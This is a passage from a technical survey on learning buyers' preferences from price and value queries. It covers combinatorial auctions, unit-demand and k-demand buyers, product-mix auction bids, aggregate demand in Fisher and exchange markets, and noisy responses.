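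Values for indivisible goods are hard to learn because items often interact. A left shoe is worth little without the right one, and a household that has just bought a sofa rarely wants a second. Twenty items form 1,048,575 non-empty sets, and each set can have a value unrelated to the others.

### Demand queries and value queries

A learner that can only post prices can still find the value of any set. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 60 to a buyer and a single shoe is worth 5. The learner prices the right shoe at zero and varies the price of the left one. The buyer takes the left shoe at any price below 55, the value it adds to the right shoe, so binary search finds 55. The learner then prices the left shoe too high for the buyer to take and uses the same search to find that the right shoe alone is worth 5. Adding 55 and 5 gives 60, the value of the pair.

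The method is due to Liad Blumrosen and Noam Nisan, and *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) works out the precision it needs. If the values and their denominators are at most $2^n$, each search takes about $5n$ halvings, and a set $S$ takes $O(|S|\,n)$ queries.

Replacing demand queries with value queries is harder than the reverse. According to *Combinatorial Contract Design*, for many natural classes of valuations, no polynomial number of value queries can replace one demand query under standard complexity assumptions. Buyers who respond to prices compare all $2^d$ sets themselves, so the learner doesn't have to.

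For example, suppose a stamp collector will pay 100 for any set that contains all the stamps missing from their album, and nothing for any other set. If a dealer offers 20 stamps at 1 each, the collector buys exactly the missing ones, so the dealer identifies them with one query. The dealer would need 20 value queries to do the same, because each one reveals only whether a set contains all the missing stamps.

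If items are gross substitutes, meaning that raising the price of one never makes the buyer give up another, the learner can work out the buyer's response to any prices using only value queries. It follows a greedy procedure, repeatedly adding the item whose extra value exceeds its price by the most and stopping when no remaining item's extra value exceeds its price. For 20 items, this takes at most 210 value queries.

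Some valuations with complements are also easy to learn from value queries. *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries* (Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, 2003) considers formulas that use each item once and combine items by adding their values, taking the largest, or counting them only if all are present. For example, a traveller might need both a flight and a hotel in the same place, and want only the best such trip. The learner can identify any of these formulas exactly with $O(d^2)$ value queries. If the formula only adds and takes maxima, the learner only needs to ask about every item and every pair. When a pair is worth the sum of its two items, the formula adds them, and when it is worth only as much as the better item, the formula takes the maximum.

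### Learning just enough to divide the goods

An auctioneer who wants to divide items among bidders for the highest total value may not need to know any bidder's valuation exactly. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) shows that finding such a division can be far easier than learning the valuations exactly.

In one example, a bidder values every set of at least $s$ items at 1 and every smaller set at 0, except that one secret set of exactly $s$ items is also worth 0. A value query can test only one candidate for the secret set. With 16 items and $s = 7$, there are 11,440 candidates, so exact learning can take more than 11,000 queries. Posted prices would not help, because the bidder buys the cheapest set of $s$ items unless it is the secret one, so each purchase also tests only one candidate.

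Yet the auctioneer can divide 16 items between two such bidders after eight value queries. The auctioneer first finds the size $s$ for bidder 1 by binary search, then finds two sets $T$ and $T'$ of that size that bidder 1 values at 1, and finally asks bidder 2 for the value of the items outside $T$. If the answer is 1, bidder 1 gets $T$ and bidder 2 gets the rest. If it is 0, bidder 1 gets $T'$ and bidder 2 gets the rest. An answer of 0 means either that the items outside $T$ are too few for bidder 2, so no division can satisfy both bidders, or that they are bidder 2's secret set, so bidder 2 values the items outside $T'$ at 1.

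Demand queries can speed up the division further. Blum and colleagues credit Nisan with a method for two bidders when one of them values a set at the sum of its items' values. The auctioneer asks this bidder for the value of each item, posts the answers as prices, and lets the other bidder choose a set. The second bidder chooses the set whose value to them most exceeds its value to the first, which maximises the total value. This takes $d$ value queries and one demand query, however complicated the second bidder's valuation is.

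For other pairs of bidders, even the best division is hard to find. Suppose 400 items form a grid of 20 rows and 20 columns. One bidder values any complete row at 1, and the other values any complete column at 1. Every row crosses every column, so the bidders cannot both get what they want this way. A coin is then tossed for each item, and the first bidder also values the full set of heads at 1, while the second also values the full set of tails at 1. The best division gives the heads to the first bidder and the tails to the second, but the auctioneer does not know which items are which. To discover the heads from the first bidder's purchases, the auctioneer must happen to post prices at which all the heads together cost no more than the cheapest row. This is unlikely because heads make up about half of every row. Blum and colleagues prove that the probability is at most 21 in $2^{20}$, or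 about 1 in 50,000, so the auctioneer needs at least about 25,000 queries on average.

The problem disappears if the auctioneer can price whole sets separately, as shops do with package deals. *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation* (Lahaie and Parkes, 2004) uses such prices to replace Angluin's equivalence queries. The method runs an exact learning algorithm for each bidder until every algorithm is ready to test its current guess. The auctioneer then computes the best division for the guessed valuations and prices that support it, and asks each bidder whether they would choose their assigned set at those prices. If a bidder prefers another set, the guess must be wrong about at least one of the two sets. Value queries on both reveal the error, and learning continues.

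If every bidder agrees, the division is optimal even if the guesses are still wrong. Let bidder $i$ receive $S_i$ at a price $p_i(S_i)$, and let $S'_i$ be any other division. The bidders' agreement means that

$$v_i(S_i) - p_i(S_i) \ge v_i(S'_i) - p_i(S'_i),$$

and the auctioneer chose the division so that it also brings in the most revenue, $\sum_i p_i(S_i) \ge \sum_i p_i(S'_i)$. Adding these inequalities gives $\sum_i v_i(S_i) \ge \sum_i v_i(S'_i)$.

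For a bidder whose valuation is a list of $t$ wanted sets, the learning algorithm makes at most $td$ value queries and $t+1$ tests. In a grid of 40 rows and 40 columns, that is about 66,000 value queries per bidder. If only individual items have prices, the lower bound for the same grid is about 13 billion queries.

Choo and colleagues save queries in the same way when the learner has to find a lottery that several people all accept. The method described earlier finds one person's acceptance limit exactly, provided that utilities and thresholds are multiples of a known step. The learner could do this for everyone, but proposing a lottery and learning only the limit of the first person who rejects it often takes fewer queries.

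In an example with three people and three options, the learner first proposes option 1 with certainty. Person 2 rejects it, so the learner finds person 2's limit and proposes probabilities of 0.375, 0.625 and 0. Person 3 rejects this, so the learner finds person 3's limit too and uses both limits to propose about 0.30, 0.58 and 0.13, which all three accept. Person 1 accepts every proposal, so the learner never has to find their limit. When the number of people is much larger than the cube of the number of options, a randomised version learns only a small fraction of the limits on average.

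### A buyer who wants at most $k$ items

Zhang and Conitzer study exact learning from a single buyer who wants at most $k$ items and has a value $v_j$ for each item $j$, a whole number from 0 to $W$. Given prices $p_j$, the buyer takes the $k$ items with the largest surplus $v_j - p_j$, or fewer if fewer than $k$ are worth their price.

An earlier section used the biased binary search for a linear buyer who could afford only one good. The full algorithm first prices all items but one too high for the buyer to want, and finds the value $v_1$ of the remaining item by ordinary binary search. It then fixes the price of this reference item at $v_1 - \frac12$, so the item always offers a surplus of exactly $\frac12$.

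For every other item $j$, the learner keeps a range from $v_j^-$ to $v_j^+$ that contains $v_j$, starting with 0 to $W$. If $r$ items are still unknown, it prices each of them at

$$p_j = v_j^+ - (v_j^+ - v_j^-)\,\frac{k\ln(r/k)}{r} - \frac12.$$

There are two kinds of answer:

- **The buyer takes the reference item.** Every unknown item they leave has a surplus of at most $\frac12$, so its value is at most $p_j + \frac12$. This removes a small share, $k\ln(r/k)/r$, from the top of each of at least $r - k$ ranges.
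- **The buyer leaves the reference item.** Since it was worth its price, they must have found $k$ better items. Each of these has a value of at least $p_j + \frac12$, so only that small top share of its range remains.

The price rule makes the two answers about equally informative. To measure progress, Zhang and Conitzer use the potential function

$$\Phi = \sum_j \ln(v_j^+ - v_j^-),$$

which falls as the ranges shrink. In the first case, each of the $r-k$ ranges lowers $\Phi$ by at least $k\ln(r/k)/r$, for a total of at least $k\ln(r/k)\,(1 - k/r)$. In the second case, $k$ ranges lower it by $\ln(r/k) - \ln\ln(r/k)$ each. When $r$ is much larger than $k$, both totals are close to $k\ln(r/k)$.

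Once a range is narrower than 1, it contains a single whole number and the learner stops asking about that item. When at most $2k$ items are left, the learner divides them into two groups of at most $k$ and searches one group at a time, pricing the other too high for the buyer to want. The buyer can then take every item in the searched group that is worth its price, so the learner can run ordinary binary searches on the whole group at once.

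### A trace with four paintings

Suppose a buyer wants one of four paintings, A to D, and values them at 60, 85, 40 and 22. The seller knows only that each value is a whole number from 0 to 100. The seller finds A's value with seven queries, then prices A at 59.5. The values of the other three paintings are still unknown and $k = 1$, so the seller prices each of them to put the top $\ln 3/3$, or about 37%, of its range of possible values above the dividing line.

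| Round | Price of B | Price of C and of D | Purchase | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | B | B is worth at least 64 |
| 2 | 86.1 | 62.9 | A | B is worth at most 86, C and D at most 63 |
| 3 | 77.6 | 39.7 | B | B is worth at least 79 |
| 4 | 83.0 | 39.7 | B | B is worth at least 84 |
| 5 | 84.9 | 39.7 | A | B is worth at most 85, C and D at most 40 |
| 6 | 84.2 | 25.0 | C | C is worth at least 26 |

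In round 5, B offers a surplus of about 0.05 and C about 0.33, both less than the 0.5 from painting A. In round 6, the buyer would have preferred B to A, but C offers a surplus of 15. The seller learns nothing new about B, because buying C shows only that C is the best choice.

After three more purchases of C, the seller knows it is worth 40. The seller then needs one query to determine whether B is worth 84 or 85, and six to find the value of D. The total is 23 queries, compared with 28 for four separate binary searches. The saving is small because there are few paintings to compare at once.

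### How many queries the buyer's choices require

Zhang and Conitzer prove that their algorithm needs at most

$$(1+o(1))\left(\frac{d\log W}{k\log(d/k)} + \frac{d}{k}\right) + O(\log W)$$

queries, where $o(1)$ goes to zero as $d/k$ grows. The first term is the initial potential, about $d\log W$, divided by the progress per query. The second term arises because the last answer about an item can shrink its range far below 1. This wastes up to about $\log(d/k)$ of progress on each item, and it takes about $d/k$ queries to make up for all $d$ items.

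Two lower bounds show that both terms are necessary. The first reuses the counting argument. The learner must learn $d \log W$ bits, but when $k$ is much smaller than $d$, a purchase of at most $k$ items reveals only about $k\log(d/k)$ bits. If all values are equally likely, even a randomised algorithm therefore needs about $d\log W/(k\log(d/k))$ queries on average.

The second bound extends the earlier example of one light good among 16. If one item is worth 0 and the others are worth 1, each query can check only the $k$ cheapest items. When $k = 5$, a learner that must always be right needs at least 19 queries to find the worthless item among 100.

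Whether posted prices beat value queries depends on $k$, the maximum number of items the buyer wants. Take 1,000 items with values from 0 to 1,023. A learner that can ask for values needs at most 1,000 queries, one for each item. If the buyer wants only one item, the two terms of Zhang and Conitzer's bound for posted prices add up to about 2,000, so value queries are better. If the buyer wants up to ten, the terms add up to about 250, or somewhat over 400 with the smaller terms that the formula omits. A learner using value queries then needs at least 751, because it has to find 10,000 bits and each answer, a whole number up to 10,230, gives at most 13.4.

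When prices are random, Zhang and Conitzer find that the number of purchases needed for statistical learning grows as $d/\varepsilon$, up to a factor of about $k$ and logarithmic factors. In their simulations with 20 to 100 items, 500 purchases brought the error below 10% in every case.

### When the values change between queries

All these results assume that the buyer's values stay the same. In another line of research on posted prices, each query goes to a buyer whose values are newly drawn at random. If half of all buyers would pay 0.80 for an item and half would pay 0.30, a price of 0.50 leads to a sale with probability one half. The learner must now learn a probability distribution, and no finite number of queries can determine an arbitrary probability exactly.

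Researchers therefore look for prices that earn almost as much as the best ones. Teng and Wang (2025), in *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer*, consider a buyer who wants one of $d$ items and whose values for them are independent and lie between 0 and 1. In each query, the learner offers one item at one price and sees whether a newly drawn value for that item is at least that price. About $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ queries, up to logarithmic factors, suffice to find prices whose expected revenue is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold takes about a thousand times as many queries, whereas finding a fixed value ten times as precisely by binary search takes only three or four more. *The Query Complexity of Uniform Pricing* (2025) studies how to find a nearly optimal price when several buyers see the same price for a single item and the learner observes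 only whether anyone would buy.

### Demand as a list of bids

Goldberg and colleagues study buyers with fixed values who may want several units of each good. They assume strong substitutes, meaning that when some prices rise, the buyer never buys fewer units of a good whose price has not changed and never buys more units in total.

This work is meant to help bidders in the product-mix auction, which Paul Klemperer designed and the Bank of England has used since 2011 to lend to commercial banks. The goods are loans against different kinds of collateral, and the prices correspond to interest rates. Bidders describe their demand as a list of bids, but may find it easier to say what they would take at given prices. The learner must turn these answers into the list of bids.

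Each bid has a weight and lists an amount offered for one unit of each good. A bid of $(5, 2)$ with weight 1 acts like a buyer who wants a single item. It buys one unit of whichever good gives the larger surplus, $5 - p_1$ or $2 - p_2$, and nothing if both are negative. The bidder's demand is the sum of the purchases of all the bids.

Some demands also need bids with negative weight, which subtract from the total. Suppose someone values a red jacket or a blue jacket at 3, but both together at only 4. Bids of $(3,3)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with weight 1, and a bid of $(1,1)$ with weight $-1$, give the right purchases at all positive prices:

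| Prices of red and blue | (3, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1), weight −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2.5 | red | none | none | none | red |
| 0.5 and 2 | red | red | none | minus red | red |
| 0.5 and 0.2 | blue | red | blue | minus blue | red and blue |

Baldwin and Klemperer proved that a list of positive and negative bids can represent any strong-substitutes demand, and that each demand's list is unique once we merge bids with the same offers. Exact learning here means finding that list.

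If all $b$ bids are positive and offer whole numbers up to $M$, the learner can find them one at a time. Suppose the bids are $(5, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, each with weight 1. The learner first prices good 2 so high that no bid buys it, then uses binary search to find the highest price at which any bid buys good 1, which is 5.

To find the first bid's offer for good 2, the learner compares purchases at two prices of good 1, just below and just above 5. When good 2 costs 2.5, the bidder buys one unit of each good if good 1 costs 4.75, but only the unit of good 2 if good 1 costs 5.25. The first bid causes this difference. When good 2 costs 1.5, the first bid prefers good 2 at either price of good 1, so the bidder buys two units of good 2 both times. The first bid's offer for good 2 is therefore 2.

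The learner now knows the bid $(5, 2)$ and can subtract its purchases from every later answer, which leaves only the bid $(3, 6)$. With $d$ goods, each bid takes $d$ binary searches, so learning all $b$ bids takes $O(db\log M)$ queries. Any method needs at least on the order of $b\log M$ queries, by the counting argument.

### The island gadget

Negative bids make learning much harder because they can cancel the effect of positive ones except at nearby prices. For example, suppose a bidder for a single good has one bid at every whole number, and so takes one more unit each time the price falls past a whole number. If we add bids of weight 1 at 4 and 7 and of weight $-1$ at 5 and 6, the bidder takes one unit more than before when the price is between 6 and 7, and one unit fewer when it is between 4 and 5. Demand is unchanged at all other prices, so a learner that never tries a price between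 4 and 7 cannot detect the extra bids.

Goldberg and colleagues call the version for $d$ goods an island gadget. It consists of $2^{d+1}$ bids of weight 1 or $-1$ at the corners of two small cubes. It affects demand only if the price of every good lies within a particular interval of length 3. An adversary can place the island at any point of a grid with $g$ positions in each direction. The intervals for different positions do not overlap, so each query can check only one of the $g^d$ points. In the worst case, the learner needs $g^d - 1$ queries to find the island.

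The island alone would make the bidder violate strong substitutes, but the adversary can prevent this by adding fewer than $8gd^2$ ordinary positive bids along the edges of the price range. For three goods and $g = 10$, fewer than 750 bids can hide the island in any of 1,000 places. For $g = 100$, fewer than 7,300 bids can hide it in any of a million places, so ten times as many bids require about a thousand times as many queries. For a fixed number of goods, the number of queries grows at least like $b^d$.

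An algorithm by Goldberg and colleagues matches this growth. It finds the $O(bd^2)$ flat surfaces in price space where demand changes. Every bid lies at a point where $d$ of these surfaces meet, so the algorithm checks all such points with queries at nearby prices. For fixed $d$, it takes $O(b\log M + b^d)$ queries, and the two lower bounds show that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Goldberg and colleagues suggest future work on extending the faster method for positive bids to lists with a few negative ones.

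## Several buyers observed only in total

A shop's sales figures often show how much customers bought in total, but not who bought what. If a seller could see each customer's purchases separately, it could run a single-buyer algorithm for each customer. Bei and colleagues study the harder case in which the seller sees only the totals.

The model is a Fisher market with $d$ divisible goods and $N$ buyers. Each buyer $i$ has a fixed budget $b_i$ and a fixed utility function, both unknown to the learner. In an aggregate demand query, the learner sets a price $p_j$ for each good $j$, every buyer requests the best bundle they can afford, and the learner sees the total amount $Z_j$ requested of each good. The learner can then calculate the total spending on each good, $p_jZ_j$.

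The learner can no longer set the budgets. Requests also have no cap, so a buyer with a linear utility function spends the whole budget on the good with the highest $a_j/p_j$, and the buyers may together ask for more than the seller has.

### What the totals never reveal

If two buyers swap their utility functions and budgets, every total stays the same. The learner can therefore find out that one of the buyers has a budget of 6 and prefers lentils to rice, but not which one.

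Two buyers with the same linear utility function and budgets of 2 and 4 also request the same total as one such buyer with a budget of 6. The learner can find only which functions are present and how much money belongs to each. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, note that this is true of all homothetic buyers, including CES and Leontief buyers. Knowing $N$ does not always help, because if there are three buyers and the learner finds two functions, it cannot tell which function two of the buyers share.

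The totals are even less informative about Cobb–Douglas buyers, who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. Suppose the buyers together always spend 1 on good 1 and 2 on good 2. They could be three identical buyers who each split a budget of 1 in the ratio 1 to 2, or two buyers, one with a budget of 1 who buys only good 1 and one with a budget of 2 who buys only good 2.

These two groups fare differently when the price of good 1 rises from 1 to 32 and the price of good 2 falls from 64 to 32. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev measure the effect on each buyer by the change in income that would have been equally good or bad at the old prices. The three identical buyers lose 1.5 in total. In the other group, one buyer gains 2 and the other loses about 0.97, for a net gain of about 1.03. (The paper prints the gain as $63/32$, but the two effects add up to $33/32$.) Total demand therefore can't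 show whether the change helps or harms the buyers as a group.

The learner must also assume the right family of utility functions. With two goods, a group of Leontief buyers who want the goods in suitably varied proportions has the same total demand as a single CES buyer with $\rho = -1$. An exact match requires infinitely many Leontief buyers, but a finite group can come arbitrarily close.

### Two linear buyers and two goods

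Suppose Ana has 6 to spend and values a kilogram of lentils at $5/3$ kilograms of rice, while Ben has 4 to spend and values it at $2/3$ kilograms. The learner knows only that these values are ratios of whole numbers up to 7.

The learner keeps the price of rice at 1 and varies the price of lentils. Each buyer switches from lentils to rice when the price of lentils passes the value that buyer places on lentils. Total spending on rice rises in steps, and the height of each step is the combined budget of the buyers who switch there. The learner finds the steps by binary search, halving a price range only if spending on rice differs between its ends.

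| Price of lentils | Total request | Money spent on rice | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 kg of rice | 10 | All values are at most 4 |
| 2 | 10 kg of rice | 10 | All values are at most 2 |
| 1 | 4 kg of rice, 6 kg of lentils | 4 | A budget of 6 is between 1 and 2, and a budget of 4 is between 0 and 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 kg of rice, 4 kg of lentils | 4 | The 6 is between 1.5 and 2 |
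| 1.75 | 10 kg of rice | 10 | The 6 is between 1.5 and 1.75 |
| 1.625 | 4 kg of rice, 3.69 kg of lentils | 4 | The 6 is between 1.625 and 1.75 |
| 1.6875 | 10 kg of rice | 10 | The 6 is at $5/3$ |
| 0.5 | 20 kg of lentils | 0 | The 4 is between 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 kg of rice, 8 kg of lentils | 4 | The 4 is between 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | 16 kg of lentils | 0 | The 4 is between 0.625 and 0.75 |
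| 0.6875 | 4 kg of rice, 8.73 kg of lentils | 4 | The 4 is at $2/3$ |

After 11 queries, the learner knows both values and the budget behind each. It does not know which belongs to Ana, or whether the budget of 4 belongs to one person or several. (Bei and colleagues shift each price slightly so that it never equals a possible value and no buyer is indifferent.)

A few queries give a rough picture. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev point out that, with two goods, the share of total spending that goes to one good equals the share of income held by buyers who value that good above the current price ratio. At a lentil price of 1, for example, 60% of the money goes on lentils, so buyers with 60% of the income value lentils more than rice.

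### Matching values across goods

If beans are also for sale, and Ana values them at $1/2$ and Ben at 2, again in kilograms of rice, the learner can find these two values with a second set of searches. The searches don't show which bean value goes with which lentil value. The learner could pair them here by matching budgets, but not if Ana and Ben had the same amount to spend.

The learner instead tests every combination. It sets the price of rice to 1 and prices lentils and beans just above the two values in the combination. Buyers then spend their money on rice only if their values for lentils and beans are no higher than the tested values. The learner goes through the combinations in increasing order and subtracts the budgets it has already assigned to buyers who would choose rice at these prices.

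| Lentils | Beans | Money spent on rice | Already assigned | Budget for this combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2/3$ | $1/2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2/3$ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $5/3$ | $1/2$ | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| $5/3$ | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The learner discards the two combinations with a budget of zero, and the other two describe Ben and Ana.

With $N = 10$ buyers and 20 goods, there could be $10^{19}$ combinations. Bei and colleagues therefore add one good at a time and price the remaining goods so high that nobody buys them. At most $N$ combinations remain after each step, and each can be extended in at most $N$ ways, so there are at most about 100 combinations to test per good.

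Some buyers may place no value on rice. To find them, the learner makes each good $2^n + 1$ times as expensive as the one before. Every buyer then spends the whole budget on the first good in the list that they value. The learner groups the buyers by the good they bought and repeats the method for each group, with that good in place of rice.

Finding the possible values takes $O(Nn)$ queries per good, and testing the combinations takes $O(N^2)$. The total for linear buyers is

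$$O(N^2d + Nnd).$$

The learner does not need to know $N$ in advance.

The learner could remove the first term by identifying one buyer completely and subtracting their purchases before looking for the next, as Goldberg and colleagues do with positive bids. This gives a bound of $O(Nnd)$ for linear buyers (an original calculation, not a published theorem). In the example, the learner first finds the lowest lentil value, $2/3$. It then keeps the price of lentils just above $2/3$, so that only Ben might still choose rice, and searches for his bean value. After it subtracts Ben's budget of 4, only Ana is left.

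### Separating Leontief buyers by factorisation

Suppose one cook has 6 to spend and uses one part flour to two parts milk, and another has 4 to spend and uses equal parts. If flour and milk each cost 1 per unit, the cooks together buy 4 units of flour and 6 of milk. A single cook with 10 to spend who uses two parts flour to three parts milk would buy the same amounts, so the learner needs further queries to find out how many recipes there are.

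It is convenient to scale each buyer's weights so that good 1 has weight 1. Buyer $i$ then requests $b_i/(p_1 + a_{i2}p_2 + \dots + a_{id}p_d)$ units of good 1. Bei and colleagues set the price of good 1 to $s$ and the prices of the other goods to $t, t^2, \dots, t^{d-1}$. Total demand for good 1 is then

$$Z_1 = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{s + a_{i2}t + a_{i3}t^2 + \dots + a_{id}t^{d-1}} = \frac{P(s,t)}{Q(s,t)},$$

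where $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials and $Q$ is the product of all the denominators. For the two cooks,

$$Z_1 = \frac{6}{s+2t} + \frac{4}{s+t} = \frac{10s + 14t}{s^2 + 3st + 2t^2}.$$

Each query gives one linear equation, $P(s,t) = Z_1\,Q(s,t)$, in the unknown coefficients of $P$ and $Q$. After enough queries at suitable prices, the learner can solve for the coefficients and factor $Q$. For the cooks, the factors are $s + 2t$ and $s + t$, which are the two recipes.

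No other factorisation is possible, because each factor is linear in $s$ with coefficient 1 and so cannot be split further. With more goods, the power of $t$ shows which good each coefficient belongs to. The budgets then follow from the numerator, because $10s + 14t = b_1(s+t) + b_2(s+2t)$ only if $b_1 = 6$ and $b_2 = 4$.

If some buyers do not use good 1, the learner computes what the known buyers request, subtracts it from the total demand for good 2, and repeats the method. It can reuse the answers it already has. Bei and colleagues use $2N^3d + 1$ queries, which is $O(N^3d)$. For 10 buyers and 20 goods, that is 40,001.

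Another choice of prices needs far fewer (again an original calculation). Scale each buyer's weights to add up to 1 instead, and let good $k$ cost $q_k + y$, where the learner fixes the numbers $q_k$ and varies only $y$. One unit of utility then costs buyer $i$ the amount $r_i + y$, with $r_i = \sum_k a_{ik}q_k$, so

$$Z_k = \sum_i \frac{b_i a_{ik}}{r_i + y} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_k Z_k = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{r_i + y}.$$

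The second sum depends on $2N$ unknown numbers, the $r_i$ and the $b_i$. The learner sees the total spending, so it knows the sum of the budgets. It can find the remaining unknowns from $2N - 1$ different values of $y$. The total demands for the individual goods in the same queries then give linear equations for the weights $a_{ik}$.

This works if different recipes always have different $r_i$, which the learner can ensure by setting $q_k = (2^{2n}+1)^k$. For 10 buyers, the method needs 19 queries, regardless of the number of goods.

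Both methods require exact amounts. If milk costs 2 and flour costs 1, the two cooks together request about 2.53 units of flour and 3.73 of milk. The single cook who matched them at equal prices would request 2.50 and 3.75. A measuring error of little more than 1% could therefore make the two cooks indistinguishable from the single one.

### CES buyers with a common $\rho$

Bei and colleagues reduce the CES case to the Leontief case by a change of variables. With $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$ as before, total demand for good $j$ satisfies

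$$p_j^{\sigma} Z_j = \sum_i \frac{b_i\, a_{ij}^{\sigma}}{\sum_k a_{ik}^{\sigma}\, p_k^{1-\sigma}}.$$

The right-hand side is the total demand of Leontief buyers with weights $a_{ij}^{\sigma}$ who face prices $p_k^{1-\sigma}$. The learner chooses the actual prices so that these modified prices have the values the Leontief method requires, then multiplies each observed total by $p_j^{\sigma}$. The bound is again $O(N^3d)$.

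The reduction works only if all buyers have the same $\rho$ and the learner knows it. Buyers with different values of $\rho$ would need different modified prices. The reduction also fails at $\rho = 0$, the Cobb–Douglas case, where $\sigma = 1$ and every modified price equals 1 whatever the learner charges. No other method could succeed in that case either, since different groups of Cobb–Douglas buyers can have the same total demand at all prices.

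### People who bring goods instead of money

In an exchange market, people arrive with goods, sell them at the posted prices and spend the proceeds. Their budgets change with the prices, so the learner has to find out what each person owns as well as what they like.

For linear utilities, Bei and colleagues make every query twice, raising the price of one good $k$ by a tiny amount $\varepsilon'$ the second time. The increase is too small to change which good anyone buys, but it gives everyone who owns good $k$ slightly more money. If raising the price of lentils by 0.001 increases spending on rice by 0.0004, the people who buy rice must own 0.4 kilograms of lentils between them.

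The change in spending divided by $\varepsilon'$ thus takes the place of money spent in the earlier algorithm, and each person's holding of good $k$ takes the place of the budget. Running the algorithm once for each good takes

$$O(N^2d^2 + Nnd^2)$$

queries. Bei and colleagues give $\varepsilon' = 2^{-8n-2}$ as a safe choice. For parameters with ten digits this is about $2 \times 10^{-25}$, so the learner would have to observe extremely small changes in spending.

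They leave exchange markets with Leontief and CES utilities as an open problem. For Leontief utilities, no method can succeed in every case. Suppose one cook owns $1/3$ of a unit of flour and $2/3$ of milk, and another owns $2/3$ of flour and $1/3$ of milk. If each cook's recipe uses flour and milk in the proportions that cook owns, both request exactly what they brought at any prices, and the total is always one unit of each good. Two cooks who each own half a unit of both goods and use equal parts also request one unit of each good together, so the learner cannot distinguish the two pairs.

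### Related problems with other data or goals

No later paper appears to improve Bei and colleagues' bounds for the same problem, but several study related problems. A seller who only wants prices at which demand equals supply does not have to learn the utility functions. *Ascending-Price Algorithms for Unknown Markets* (2015) finds such prices from aggregate demand queries, using binary search to choose price increases for groups of goods. The number of people, their utilities and their possessions remain unknown.

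Other researchers assume that the learner sees individual choices but cannot repeatedly question the same people at prices it chooses. In *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference* (2022), each observed person has a linear utility function drawn at random from a distribution that the learner tries to learn. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) takes the prices and each buyer's bundle from a Fisher market in equilibrium and searches for utility parameters and budgets that would produce that equilibrium.

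Total demand reveals much more if incomes vary and the learner knows each buyer's income. When one buyer's income rises and nothing else changes, the change in total demand is due to that buyer alone. Malhotra and colleagues show that finitely many observations of a single buyer settle any strict preference between two bundles, and they use this fact to extend the result to several buyers. The extension also requires that different preferences lead to different total demand at some prices and incomes. The learner also knows whose preferences it has found, because it knows whose income changed.

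## When the assumptions fail, and when exactness is unnecessary

The exact algorithms assume that the buyer never makes a mistake and has a utility function in the expected class. They also assume that the learner can charge any price, and that the buyer does not care how the learner will use the answers. Real buyers and sellers can violate all these assumptions. A seller also may not need the exact utility function, because its aim is usually profit.

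### Wrong answers

A binary search never returns to a range it has discarded, which is why a mistake at the first price turned the earlier ratio of $5/3$ into 4. A mistake at the fourth price, 1.5, causes a smaller error. If the buyer takes rice there instead of lentils, the learner keeps the range from 1 to 1.5. Every later answer then narrows the range towards 1.5, and the learner outputs $3/2$.

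If mistakes are independent, so that the buyer has a fresh chance to answer correctly each time, the learner can repeat every query and go with the majority. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, calculates the cost. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability at most $\alpha < 1/2$, and the search would take $m$ queries without errors. If the learner asks each query $R$ times, the search fails with probability at most

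$$m\,e^{-R(1/2-\alpha)^2},$$

which is below $\delta$ once $R \ge \ln(m/\delta)/(1/2-\alpha)^2$.

For the search with nine halvings, an error rate of 10% and $\delta = 0.05$, this formula gives 33 repetitions. The formula is conservative, and a direct calculation shows that seven are enough, for a total of 63 purchases. The search that needs 780 queries for 20 goods and ten-digit weights needs 15 repetitions of each query, or 11,700 purchases. Even then, the chance that the result is exactly right is only 95%.

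The calculation also requires a limit on the number of queries that holds even after wrong answers. *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) has to prove such a limit for its more complicated search. Binary search has one automatically, because the learner fixes the number of halvings in advance.

Nowak also describes a method that needs fewer queries and never discards a candidate. The learner starts by giving every candidate ratio the same weight. After each answer, it multiplies the weights of the candidates that fit the answer by $1-\beta$ and the others by $\beta$, where $\beta$ is between $\alpha$ and $1/2$. It then chooses the next price to split the total weight as evenly as possible. A wrong answer lowers the true ratio's share of the total weight, but later correct answers raise it again.

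The best methods of this kind need about $\log_2 N / I(\alpha)$ answers for $N$ candidates, plus smaller terms, according to *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021). Here

$$I(\alpha) = 1 + \alpha\log_2\alpha + (1-\alpha)\log_2(1-\alpha)$$

is the information in one unreliable answer, which is 0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%. With a million candidates, the main term is 38 answers. Majority voting needs nine repetitions of 20 queries, or 180. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that no method can do much better than $\log_2 N/I(\alpha)$ on average.

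### Mistakes that repetition cannot fix

Assuming a fixed error rate is optimistic for a buyer, because people make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal. Economists often use the logit model, in which a person picks the better of two options with probability $1/(1+e^{-D/\theta})$, where $D$ is the difference in utility and $\theta$ measures how erratic the person is.

Suppose utility is measured in kilograms of rice and $\theta = 0.1$. At the first price in the search, 4, the buyer with ratio $5/3$ chooses correctly 99.7% of the time. At the last price, 1.6875, the two options differ in utility by only 0.012, and the buyer chooses correctly 53% of the time. The learner would need to repeat that query about 1,400 times to be 99% sure of the answer. A price midway between $5/3$ and the next candidate, $7/4$, would still require about 360 repetitions. The guarantee in Near-Optimal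 Smooth Convex Optimization does not cover error probabilities that approach $1/2$ in this way.

Repeating a query doesn't help if the buyer makes the same mistake every time. *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle* (2021) studies two models of such errors. In one, each comparison is wrong with a fixed probability, and repeating it always gives the same answer. In the other, a comparison can be wrong whenever the two values differ by less than a certain factor.

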